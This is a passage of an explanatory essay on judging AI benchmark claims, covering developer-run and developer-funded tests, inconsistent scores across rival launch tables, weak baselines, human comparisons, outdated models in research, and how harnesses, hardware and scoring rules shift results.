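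Two of the tests, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, have the even more ambitious aim of tracking progress towards "Expert AGI", an artificial general intelligence that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework this definition comes from is vague about which tasks count and how to find the 90th percentile. A reader cannot tell from a score on either test how close a model is to that level.

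### Tests that only the developer can run

The opening table for GPT-5.5 includes "Expert-SWE (Internal)", OpenAI's own set of long programming tasks. OpenAI estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. The cells for Claude and Gemini are blank, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* also mentions. The result could therefore support a claim that OpenAI's models have improved, but not that they outperform competitors' models.

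Even the improvement is hard to judge, because OpenAI does not give the number of tasks. If the two scores are independent, a gap of 4.6 points is statistically significant only with about 750 tasks or more. If they have the correlation of 0.55 from the worked example in the previous section, about 340 tasks would be enough. A test with several hundred 20-hour tasks would be unusually large, so the gap could well be due to chance.

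Ganhotra gives similar examples from other companies. Anthropic reported an internal coding test for Opus 4.7 and compared the model only with its predecessor. Cursor, which makes programming software, led its May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench. Ganhotra objects that outsiders cannot check these numbers, and wants every published score to come with an audit trail showing how people reviewed the tasks, any unstated requirements in the tests, and what the developer did to prevent leaks.

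The questions in a developer's in-house tests are not on the public web, so models are less likely to have memorised them, and the developer can base them on the work its customers do. But the developer also writes the questions, marks the answers and decides whether to publish the score.

Some tests made by developers are open to others. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks checked by people, in August 2024, and competitors reported scores on it for more than a year. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly made and then used to advertise its own models. OpenAI had made ten of them. Nineteen of the 36 came out in 2025.

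### Who owns the test and who paid for it

In Baack and colleagues' data on the tests that developers cite, 43.9% of test authors work in industry and 39.0% at universities. For tests published in 2025, the industry share is 49.3%, or 64.5% if only those used by Western developers are counted. These percentages count people rather than tests, so papers with long author lists weigh more. The apparent rise in the industry share is also uncertain because the data come from a single year of releases. The older tests included are those that developers still used in 2025, and they may not be typical of their time.

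An AI developer's ownership of a benchmark's answers is a more serious concern than industry authorship, which is not necessarily a conflict of interest. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned its 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has access to the solutions, except those to 50 held-out problems that Epoch AI was still preparing at the time.

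The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not explain who had access to the answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI acknowledged that many had not, and that it should have been more open with them.

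A company that has a test's answers can benefit without training on them, by measuring each new version of a model on the test and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's access is documented, but any misuse of it is only suspected. OpenAI staff denied that they had trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o3 and its predecessor o1.

Epoch AI concedes in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access has "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's FrontierMath results. It has promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to give all AI companies equal access. OpenAI still uses FrontierMath to advertise its models. FrontierMath scores fill two of the nine rows in the opening table on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 page. One row covers the hardest tier, on which GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22.9%. The page does not mention that OpenAI commissioned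 the test. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, tells its readers about the funding.

Humanity's Last Exam has a looser tie to a developer. One of its hundreds of authors, Alexandr Wang, ran Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test, and became Meta's AI chief in 2025. This may matter when Meta cites the test, but authorship is much weaker evidence of an advantage than a contract entitling a developer to the solutions.

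### Charts that do not match their numbers

A chart can mislead readers who look only at its bars. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, the bar for the model's coding score of 52.8% was nearly twice as tall as the bar for its older o3 model, which had scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, which had scored 30.8%, as Futurism's *Off the Charts* reports. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* also describes mislabelled bars in a graph about deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a "mega chart screwup", and the company apologised for what it said was an unintentional error. The mistakes were so easy to spot that an accident seems the most likely explanation.

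A correctly drawn chart can still mislead if its axis doesn't start at zero. If model A scores 81% and model B scores 79.4%, their bars look almost the same height when the axis starts at zero, but A's bar is more than twice as tall as B's when it starts at 78%.

### Whether models do better on the tests that developers report

If developers train their models towards the tests they advertise, the models should seem more capable on those tests than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for such a difference. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first placed models and tests on a common scale with this formula:

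score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73% on that test. The researchers found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They can then compare two models that were never run on the same test.

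The researchers then counted a test as reported if any of eight large developers had ever published its own model's score on it. The unreported tests tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only tests from 2024 onwards and compared nine reported tests with ten unreported ones. They estimated each model's capability once from each group, placing one test in both groups to keep the two scales aligned. They repeated this with different shared tests and averaged the results.

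Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, or two months, but at their own estimate of 0.55 units a year it is about two and a half months. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they divided the tests at random 100 times for each shared test. The gap was at least as large in 10% to 37% of the random divisions, depending on the shared test, so the result is not statistically significant.

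The result is good evidence that developers have not hugely inflated their models' abilities on the tests they report. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because 19 tests are few and the gap was in the direction that gaming would produce. An advantage of 0.12 units would also matter among the ten best models, which were within about 0.2 units of one another. The study averaged over all models, so a single developer's gaming would barely have changed the result. It also left out systems that their makers had heavily tuned for one test. Google DeepMind, which funded the study, is one of the eight developers.

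The method is even less suited to detecting selective reporting. In the invented example of models A, B and C, every developer left out the tests that hurt its model. But each of the six tests appears in at least one developer's launch table, so all six would count as reported, and there would be no unreported tests to compare them with.

Ho and colleagues also found that models from different companies have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Because of these differences, a developer can often find tests on which its model leads without having trained the model for them.

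## Checking what the system was compared with

A developer can get scores for rival models by testing them itself or by copying scores that someone else has published. Either way, a reader should check whether all the scores in a row of the developer's table come from the same version of the test, run under the same conditions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models in the first week of September 2026, and several rows in their launch tables mixed scores from different test versions or conditions.

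### Four launches in one week

DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks, written from scratch so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on it, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Each company tested its own model, so the scores do not come from one controlled experiment, as Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Google and Meta took their rivals' scores from the official leaderboard, which is run by the company Datacurve. OpenAI does not name its source, but its figure for Fable 5.1 matches the 67.4% in Anthropic's system card for the model.

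Three of the launches compared the new model with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The figures below come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google's launch table, which the software company Vellum reproduced on its blog.

| DeepSWE score (%) | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own new model | 73.7 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
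| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

Meta and OpenAI each published a table in which their own model comes first. OpenAI launched Astra after Meta had published its 75.4% score, but OpenAI's table has no column for Muse Spark. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google claimed only that its model outperforms "most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE.

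The scores for Opus 5 probably differ because of rounding. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) reports that on 4 September the official leaderboard listed Opus 5 at 74% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73%. Meta seems to have printed those whole numbers with a zero after the decimal point. A difference this small can still change the order of two models. Opus 5 is 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's table and 0.1 points behind it in OpenAI's.

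These leads are not a sound basis for choosing a model. Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over Astra is about one and a half tasks, and a score of about 75% from a single run of 113 tasks has a standard error of about four points. Meta also tested Muse Spark at its maximum reasoning effort, which customers could not yet use at launch. Meta did use the same harness as the leaderboard, so its comparison with scores borrowed from there was closer to fair than many such comparisons.

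Fable 5.1 is further behind on DeepSWE. It scored 67.4%, which was the lowest score of the week and lower than that of Anthropic's own Opus 5. Anthropic attributes some of the failures to hidden tests that reject valid solutions. The system card's passage on DeepSWE gives no other model's score, so a reader of that passage alone would not know that Fable 5.1 ranked last.

### Four scores for the same model

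The discrepancies are larger on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its 108 tasks, such as filing an expenses claim, take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has many checkpoints. A model's partial score is the average share of checkpoints it reaches, and its strict score is the share of tasks on which it reaches every checkpoint. The launch tables and Steel.dev, a website that tracks results on the test, give four different partial scores for Claude Opus 5.

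| Partial score | Where it appears | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 75.4% | Anthropic, with Fable 5.1 | August tasks, with later corrections to tasks and grading |
| 70.6% | Anthropic, earlier | An earlier version of the tasks |
| 70.2% | OpenAI | Official settings, only the tasks that work offline |
| 68.3% | Meta | Matches a run by Snorkel AI, which helped to create the test |

Anthropic got its 75.4% for Opus 5 after correcting errors in the tasks and grading scripts, and it reported those errors to the test's authors. It re-ran its older models under the same conditions, so its comparison of Fable 5.1 (77.9%) with Opus 5 (75.4%) and Fable 5 (72.9%) is fair. It also warned that these scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. According to Marie, Google copied the 75.4% into its own table anyway. If Google tested Gemini on the uncorrected tasks, the comparison made Gemini look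 worse than it was.

OpenAI was more careful. It rejected Anthropic's modified run in a footnote and used a score that the test's developers had reproduced. On that basis Astra beat Opus 5 by 72.6% to 70.2%. But none of the three rows in OpenAI's table on computer use includes a score for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released a few days earlier. The announcement still calls Astra "the world's best computer use model". OpenAI could evidently run Fable 5.1, because it reports the model's score on an internal test of safe computer use.

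Opus 5 scored 5.2 points higher in Anthropic's set-up than in OpenAI's table. If Anthropic's changes helped Fable 5.1 by the same amount, its score under OpenAI's conditions, which is missing from the table, would be 72.7% (77.9 − 5.2), almost the same as Astra's 72.6%. This is only a guess, because the changes may not have helped both models equally, but it does not support the idea that Astra was clearly ahead on this test.

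The result of Meta's comparison also depends on which score is used for Opus 5. Muse Spark's strict score of 32.0% is slightly higher than the 31.4% listed for Opus 5 in Meta's table, but well below Anthropic's strict score of 39.6% for Opus 5. Meta had a good reason to prefer the lower figure, because it came from one of the test's creators rather than from a competitor's modified run.

OpenAI did not apply its rule about modified tests everywhere. On BenchCAD, which asks a model to write code for three-dimensional parts, it accepted Anthropic's scores even though Anthropic had made three changes to the test and used a sample of 1,000 of its 17,900 files. The modified score for Fable 5.1 was 84.3%, far below Astra's 95.9%, whereas on OSWorld 2.0 the modified score would have put Fable 5.1 above Astra. There is an innocent explanation for treating the two tests differently, although the difference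 appears to suit OpenAI. BenchCAD's maintainers had already adopted two of the three changes, and Anthropic had found that its sample gave nearly the same results as the full set. OpenAI also disclosed the changes in a footnote.

### A score that nearly doubled

AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, measures whether a model can carry out office workflows across dozens of simulated business applications. Anthropic and OpenAI both report a score of 26.9% for Opus 5, while Meta reports 50.3%. Meta also reports 46.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than twice Anthropic's figure of 19.6%.

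Anthropic took its scores from Zapier's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta's page does not explain why its figures are higher. Meta may have used a public set of tasks, or scored the tasks differently, but a difference this large can hardly come from the models.

A reader who combined the tables would wrongly conclude that Muse Spark, with 49.6% in Meta's table, is almost twice as good as Opus 5, with 26.9% in the other. Meta's table puts Opus 5 slightly ahead. Both tables also rank Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits Hardt's observation that rankings carry over between tests better than scores do.

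### When a borrowed score is sound

Marie argues that copying a published score can be better than running a competitor's model in an unfamiliar or badly tuned set-up, provided that the developer names the source and the conditions are the same. The competitor has a strong incentive to get the best results from its own model.

Companies have set rules for choosing which of their rivals' scores to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* uses other companies' self-reported scores by default, but Google ran the rivals' models itself on some tests for which it found no published score. Meta promises in its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark, to use either a rival's published score or Meta's own reproduction of it, whichever is more favourable to the rival. By the time of Muse Spark 1.3, according to Tenten, Meta was choosing the highest "comparable" result, which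 leaves Meta to decide which results are comparable.

Re-testing rival models does not remove the problem. On HealthBench Professional, where an AI model grades other models' answers to clinical questions, OpenAI re-tested three Claude models using GPT-5.4 as the grader, which it described as the intended procedure. All three scored lower than in Anthropic's system card: Fable 5 fell from 63.3% to 60.9%, Fable 5.1 from 62.1% to 58.1%, and Opus 5 from 59.8% to 56.4%. Astra scored 63.4%, which puts it 2.5 points ahead of Fable 5 on OpenAI's figures but only 0.1 ahead on Anthropic's. OpenAI may well have followed the test's rules more closely, and it is right to grade every model the same way, but the size of the lead still depends on which company tested Fable 5.

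A better method is for developers to check their own set-up against a published result before using other published scores for comparison. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the public leaderboard and 29.0% in Anthropic's own run, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic could then reasonably compare its new model with scores from that leaderboard. The check is less useful for the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic took that score from OpenAI's announcement.

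Sometimes such a check reveals a specific difference in method. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, Anthropic's scores for two Claude models were about three points higher than the leaderboard's. Anthropic traced the gap to runs in which the leaderboard's harness produced no output, which the leaderboard counted as failures. The figures agreed once Anthropic excluded those runs. If Anthropic had compared its new model's score with the leaderboard's older ones, the new model would have gained about three points from the difference in counting.

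The cleanest comparison comes from an outside organisation that runs every model itself, as with the AutomationBench leaderboard. Even then, the figures can differ between reports that copy them. OpenAI reports a score of 18.1% on AutomationBench for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic reports 19.6% for the same model.

Launch tables can also change after publication. Marie pointed out on 5 September that OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeated Anthropic's scores of 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. Vellum copied these figures, along with 57.7% for Astra. OpenAI's page has since shown 44.5%, 52.6% and 57.9% respectively, so the company apparently revised the row. The new figure for Fable 5 matches the public leaderboard. Anyone quoting a launch table should therefore record the date they read it.

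### Weak rivals in research papers

Researchers usually compare their method with an older technique or the model they started from, rarely with a competitor's flagship product, and they run both sides themselves. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, note that researchers can then choose which rivals to include, and usually re-score them while running their own preferred model. A researcher may spend months improving one method and only an afternoon setting up the other.

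The clearest count of weak comparisons comes from a field outside language models. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. These equations describe processes such as the flow of air over a wing. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) compared machine learning with a weak standard method.

A speed comparison can mislead even when every number in it is correct. In a hypothetical example, a standard solver takes 100 seconds to compute an answer accurate to six digits, and a neural network takes one second to compute an answer accurate to two. The network appears 100 times faster, but if the solver can reach two-digit accuracy in half a second, the network is half as fast at that accuracy. A fair comparison has to measure both methods at the same accuracy and use the best available solver.

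The review covers specialised networks that researchers had built by 2024, so it is out of date as a guide to what AI can do now. But Armstrong and colleagues had already documented the habit in a 2009 study.

The problem of baselines that were too low reappeared in research on language models in 2025. Many papers that year reported that reinforcement learning had improved a model's reasoning, measuring the improvement from the model's score before the extra training. Chandak and colleagues (2025) compared the starting scores in seven of these papers with previously reported ones. According to Stoltz and colleagues, the starting scores were too low, and the claimed improvements largely depended on that.

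Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems, but the researchers measure only 45% because their prompt suits it badly. After training, it solves 62%. The paper reports a gain of 17 points, but the model's ability to solve the problems has improved by only two. Stoltz and colleagues list several reasons a measured score can be too low: an unsuitable prompt, a limit that cuts off long answers, or marking software that rejects correct answers. Training may teach the model to present its answers in a form the software accepts, which is useful but is not better reasoning.

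Repeating a test with more seeds reduces the effect of the random variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found, but it doesn't correct an error of this kind, such as a bad prompt. A reader can catch the error by looking up the score that the starting model's developer or another research group reported for that model on the same test. If the paper's starting score is much lower, the authors need to explain why.

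### Doctors with and without reference works

A claim that a system beats people needs a human baseline, which depends on who is tested and what they are allowed to use. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models through a medical diagnosis, had correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor would. Experienced doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20% on cases from the same collection.

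Microsoft had not let the doctors use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. This restriction tested what they knew unaided and stopped them from searching for the published cases, where they might have found the answers. But doctors normally look things up, especially when a case puzzles them. The doctors were also generalists, and the journal tends to choose cases because they are unusual. In a hospital, a generalist would often refer such a patient to a specialist. The result was therefore weak evidence of how the system compares with normal medical care.

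Microsoft's next study, published in *Science* in October 2026, let the doctors use reference materials. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the very hard journal cases right and the doctors got 36%. That lead of 47 percentage points was down from about 65 in the earlier study. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the doctors got 47%.

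The doctors' improvement from 20% to 36% can't all be credited to the reference works, since the two studies may have differed in their doctors and cases. Critics were right that the 2025 comparison was unfair, and the fairer one shows a smaller lead. But a lead of 47 points is still very large, and the system also did better than the doctors on ordinary cases, where generalists should be at less of a disadvantage. Both studies used simulated cases, so neither compares the system with a whole hospital team treating real patients.

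### Results that were already in the literature

The baseline for a claim to have solved an open problem is everything that people have already published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, maintains a website that lists them.

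GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom called the claim a dramatic misrepresentation and explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. The claim had mistakenly treated his list as a record of everything mathematicians knew. Weil deleted his post. GPT-5's search was useful, because old proofs in obscure papers can be hard to find, but it had not produced new mathematics.

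AI systems did produce new mathematics in 2026, and OpenAI handled the baseline much better in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. For more than a decade, the strongest known theorem on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the limit to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. OpenAI cited Stadlmann's result, although a comparison with the better-known 246 would have made the improvement look slightly larger. In a second proof, Astra improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs with supporting material so that mathematicians could check whether the arguments were correct and new.

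Even experts can find it difficult to establish whether a result is new. Stoltz and colleagues give the example of a Google DeepMind team that announced in *Nature* in 2023 that it had discovered 2.2 million materials. Cheetham and Seshadri reviewed the claim in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of materials that were both new and useful. Even when a computer-checked proof settles that a theorem is true, only a search of the literature can show whether somebody had already proved it.

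### Old models standing in for "AI"

Most of these errors make a new system look better than it is. A study can also make AI look worse than it is by testing an old or cheap model and reporting that model's failures as things "AI" cannot do.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, tried to measure how common this is. They searched a database of scholarly papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 18,574 papers that tested such models, in fields including medicine, law and education. They looked up the tested models on Epoch AI's capability index, which gives GPT-5 a score of 150. To calculate the gap, they subtracted the score of the models in the paper from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

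The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

Some of this lag comes from slow publication, but it was measured at the time of testing, so any later delays would add to it. Researchers also choose cheaper models. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study that used GPT-4o mini although the stronger GPT-4o was available. A small research group may be unable to afford the best model, and for some questions, such as whether a free chatbot gives safe medical advice, the cheaper model is the right choice.

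The figure of 10.45 is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text gave the date of testing, and the dates for the others are estimates. An estimate that is too late exaggerates the gap if stronger models came out in the meantime. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, about a third as large. Those papers may not be typical, since researchers who record their dates may also take more care to test recent models. There is a lag in both groups, but its usual size is uncertain.

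The papers' wording makes the lag more misleading. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. This wording was becoming more common each year. Readers of these abstracts cannot tell whether a result applies to the best system available or to one that was already out of date.

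The age of the tested model matters more for failures than for successes. Newer models can probably do a task that an old model can do, but they may also succeed where it failed, and a study that tested only the old model cannot show whether they would. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with frontier models, so they cannot say how many of the published failures would disappear. They stress that they are not accusing researchers of bad faith.

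The settings used in testing can further understate a model's performance. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor show how small handicaps could accumulate. If nine settings each reduced a model's performance to 90% of its best, and their effects were independent, the model would perform at only 39% of its best. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so the 39% figure is only an illustration.

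The paper that proposes the VERSIO-AI reporting checklist imagines a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads the headline has no reason to suspect that the study tested neither the best model nor the best way of using it. Even without the full checklist, a few more words in the abstract about what was tested could prevent much of this damage.

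## Checking how the systems were run

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To repair a program or search the web, it needs a harness, which is software that connects it to tools, so scores on such tasks depend on both the model and the harness. Marie complains that developers often publish scores with very little information about the harness.

### One attempt from start to finish

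Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the harness that the group uses for this set of software repair tasks. One attempt goes like this:

1. The harness loads the faulty program into an isolated environment without network access. It deletes the program's later edit history, which contains the human repair.
2. It sends the model a prompt that describes the fault, lists the available tools and gives a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The prompt also tells the model not to change the tests.
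3. The model replies with a command, such as opening a file. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
4. This repeats until the model submits its repair or exceeds a limit of 2 million tokens (20 million for text re-read from a cache). Past the limit, the model has to submit its work as it stands.
5. The harness runs the program's tests on the repaired code.

In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded this harness, along with the environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-ran the key models and removed the older scores from its default chart. Any older score copied elsewhere was no longer comparable with the new ones.

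The wording of the prompt often affects scores less than people expect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one open model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that spread. Contradictory prompts are a bigger problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a web-search test whose instructions were to return a blank if the answer could not be found, while the harness's instructions were to give an answer plus a flag. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the explanation was marked as an answer.

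Context handling matters when the conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens and gave it 169 repair tasks. The model solved 43 with the full conversation in order, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool outputs and stepped in if the model repeated itself or stalled. Few people would run a current model with so small a limit, so this gain is close to the most that context handling can produce.

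### The SWE-agent result

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 repair tasks with two sets of tools. It solved 7.3% in a bare command shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The difference is the often-quoted 10.7-point gain from the harness alone.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the tools, because the SWE-agent prompt included a worked demonstration and the prompt in the 7.3% run did not. With a demonstration, the bare shell reached 11.0%, which is 7.0 points below SWE-agent. When neither prompt includes a demonstration, the gap is 9.0 points.

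Yang and colleagues also removed or changed one part at a time. Without the editing command, the score fell to 10.3%. Showing the model whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered it to 12.7%, and keeping every old output in full lowered it to 15.0%. One tool was worse than nothing. A search command that displayed results one by one, as editing programs for people do, gave 12.0%, against 15.7% with no special search command at all, because the model tended to page through every result. (A score near 18% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smaller of these differences could be chance.)

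### Later comparisons with the model held fixed

GPT-4 Turbo was a weak model by today's standards, and newer studies have found more mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues ran 9 models on 9 tests, with 21,730 attempts in total. Harnesses built for a specific test beat a general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing research papers. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct.

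*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, the gap was 39.2 points.

Each combination ran only once, though, so some of the gap between the best and worst of seven runs is luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports standard deviations above 1.5 points across repeated, unchanged runs on SWE-bench Verified. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven identical runs would differ by about four points on average. If Harness-Bench scores vary as much, luck may explain most of a 5-point gap, but probably not most of a 9-point gap.

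Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated runs with the same harness as a control, which most of these studies lack. They tested seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they repeated a run with the same one. On 445 other tasks, they compared Claude Code, Anthropic's full product, with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Averaged over four models, their scores differed by 0.2 points.

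Results still depended heavily on which harness was paired with which model, so an advantage measured with one model does not carry over to the next. A third harness, OpenCode, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. Many of that model's replies had hit the output limit, and OpenCode does not let the model continue a reply that has been cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

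Some large gaps in published scores may come from poor connections between the harness and the test. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

On average, the model matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one can mostly ignore the harness. But the leading models are often only a point or two apart, and then their order can depend on which model was run with a harness that happened to suit it.

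Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much this weakens a ranking. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models:

reliability = V / (V + H/h + T/t + E/(h × t))

V is the variance between models. H is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others, T is the equivalent for tasks, and E is the remaining noise. The test uses h harnesses and t tasks. Adding tasks shrinks the T and E terms but does not change H/h. If H is as large as V, a test cannot get above 0.5 with one harness, or above 0.8 with four, however many tasks it has.

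Across nine benchmarks, estimated reliabilities were 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models inside them. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the model figures by at most 0.10. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, but they support reading an agent leaderboard as a ranking of systems.

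A developer can also tune a harness to a test until the harness contains the answers. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines software that rewrites a harness automatically to raise its score. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, 89% of the gain was overfitting. Some of the rewritten harnesses contained fixed solutions, and the most extreme no longer called the model. The overfitting did not show in scores on held-out tasks, because those tasks were constructed in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar fault in a harness from the official software for a customer-service benchmark. The harness's prompt included real test examples, so they discarded the results.

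### Memory limits and hosting services

The computer that runs the test can change the score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended memory and processing power for each. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than when Anthropic strictly enforced the recommendations.

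Raising the memory to as much as three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. It hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the model could succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which crashes under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

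Outside testers reach most models through a hosting service, which adds its own settings. Epoch AI found services that cut off answers early or returned empty ones. It also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. A new model's low score in an independent test may therefore result from a hosting fault, which the service often fixes within weeks.

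### One attempt, a vote or the best of several

A single-attempt score is based on one try at each task. Developers also report scores based on several tries, and the rule for combining those tries can affect the result more than the choice of model does.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its tries are independent.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of a correct mark |
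|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.6 | 60% |
| Majority vote of five tries | 10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ | 68% |
| pass@5: at least one of five tries is correct | 1 − 0.4⁵ | 99% |

The 99% score means little here, because flipping a coin would score 97% under the same rule. Pass@k is meaningful when something other than the answer key, such as a proof checker, can identify a correct result, because the user then gets that result.

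A product can use a majority vote because it needs no answer key, but generating five answers costs five times as much as generating one. The vote helps only if the model is right more often than it is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five answers would lower its score to 32%.

In best-of-n, the system produces n answers and a selector, such as a second model, picks one to submit. The score cannot exceed pass@n, and a selector that chose at random would, on average, only match the single-attempt score. In the example, if the selector picked a correct answer 80% of the time when there was one, best-of-five would score 79%.

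To estimate pass@k, testers usually run more than k tries per task. If c of n tries are correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

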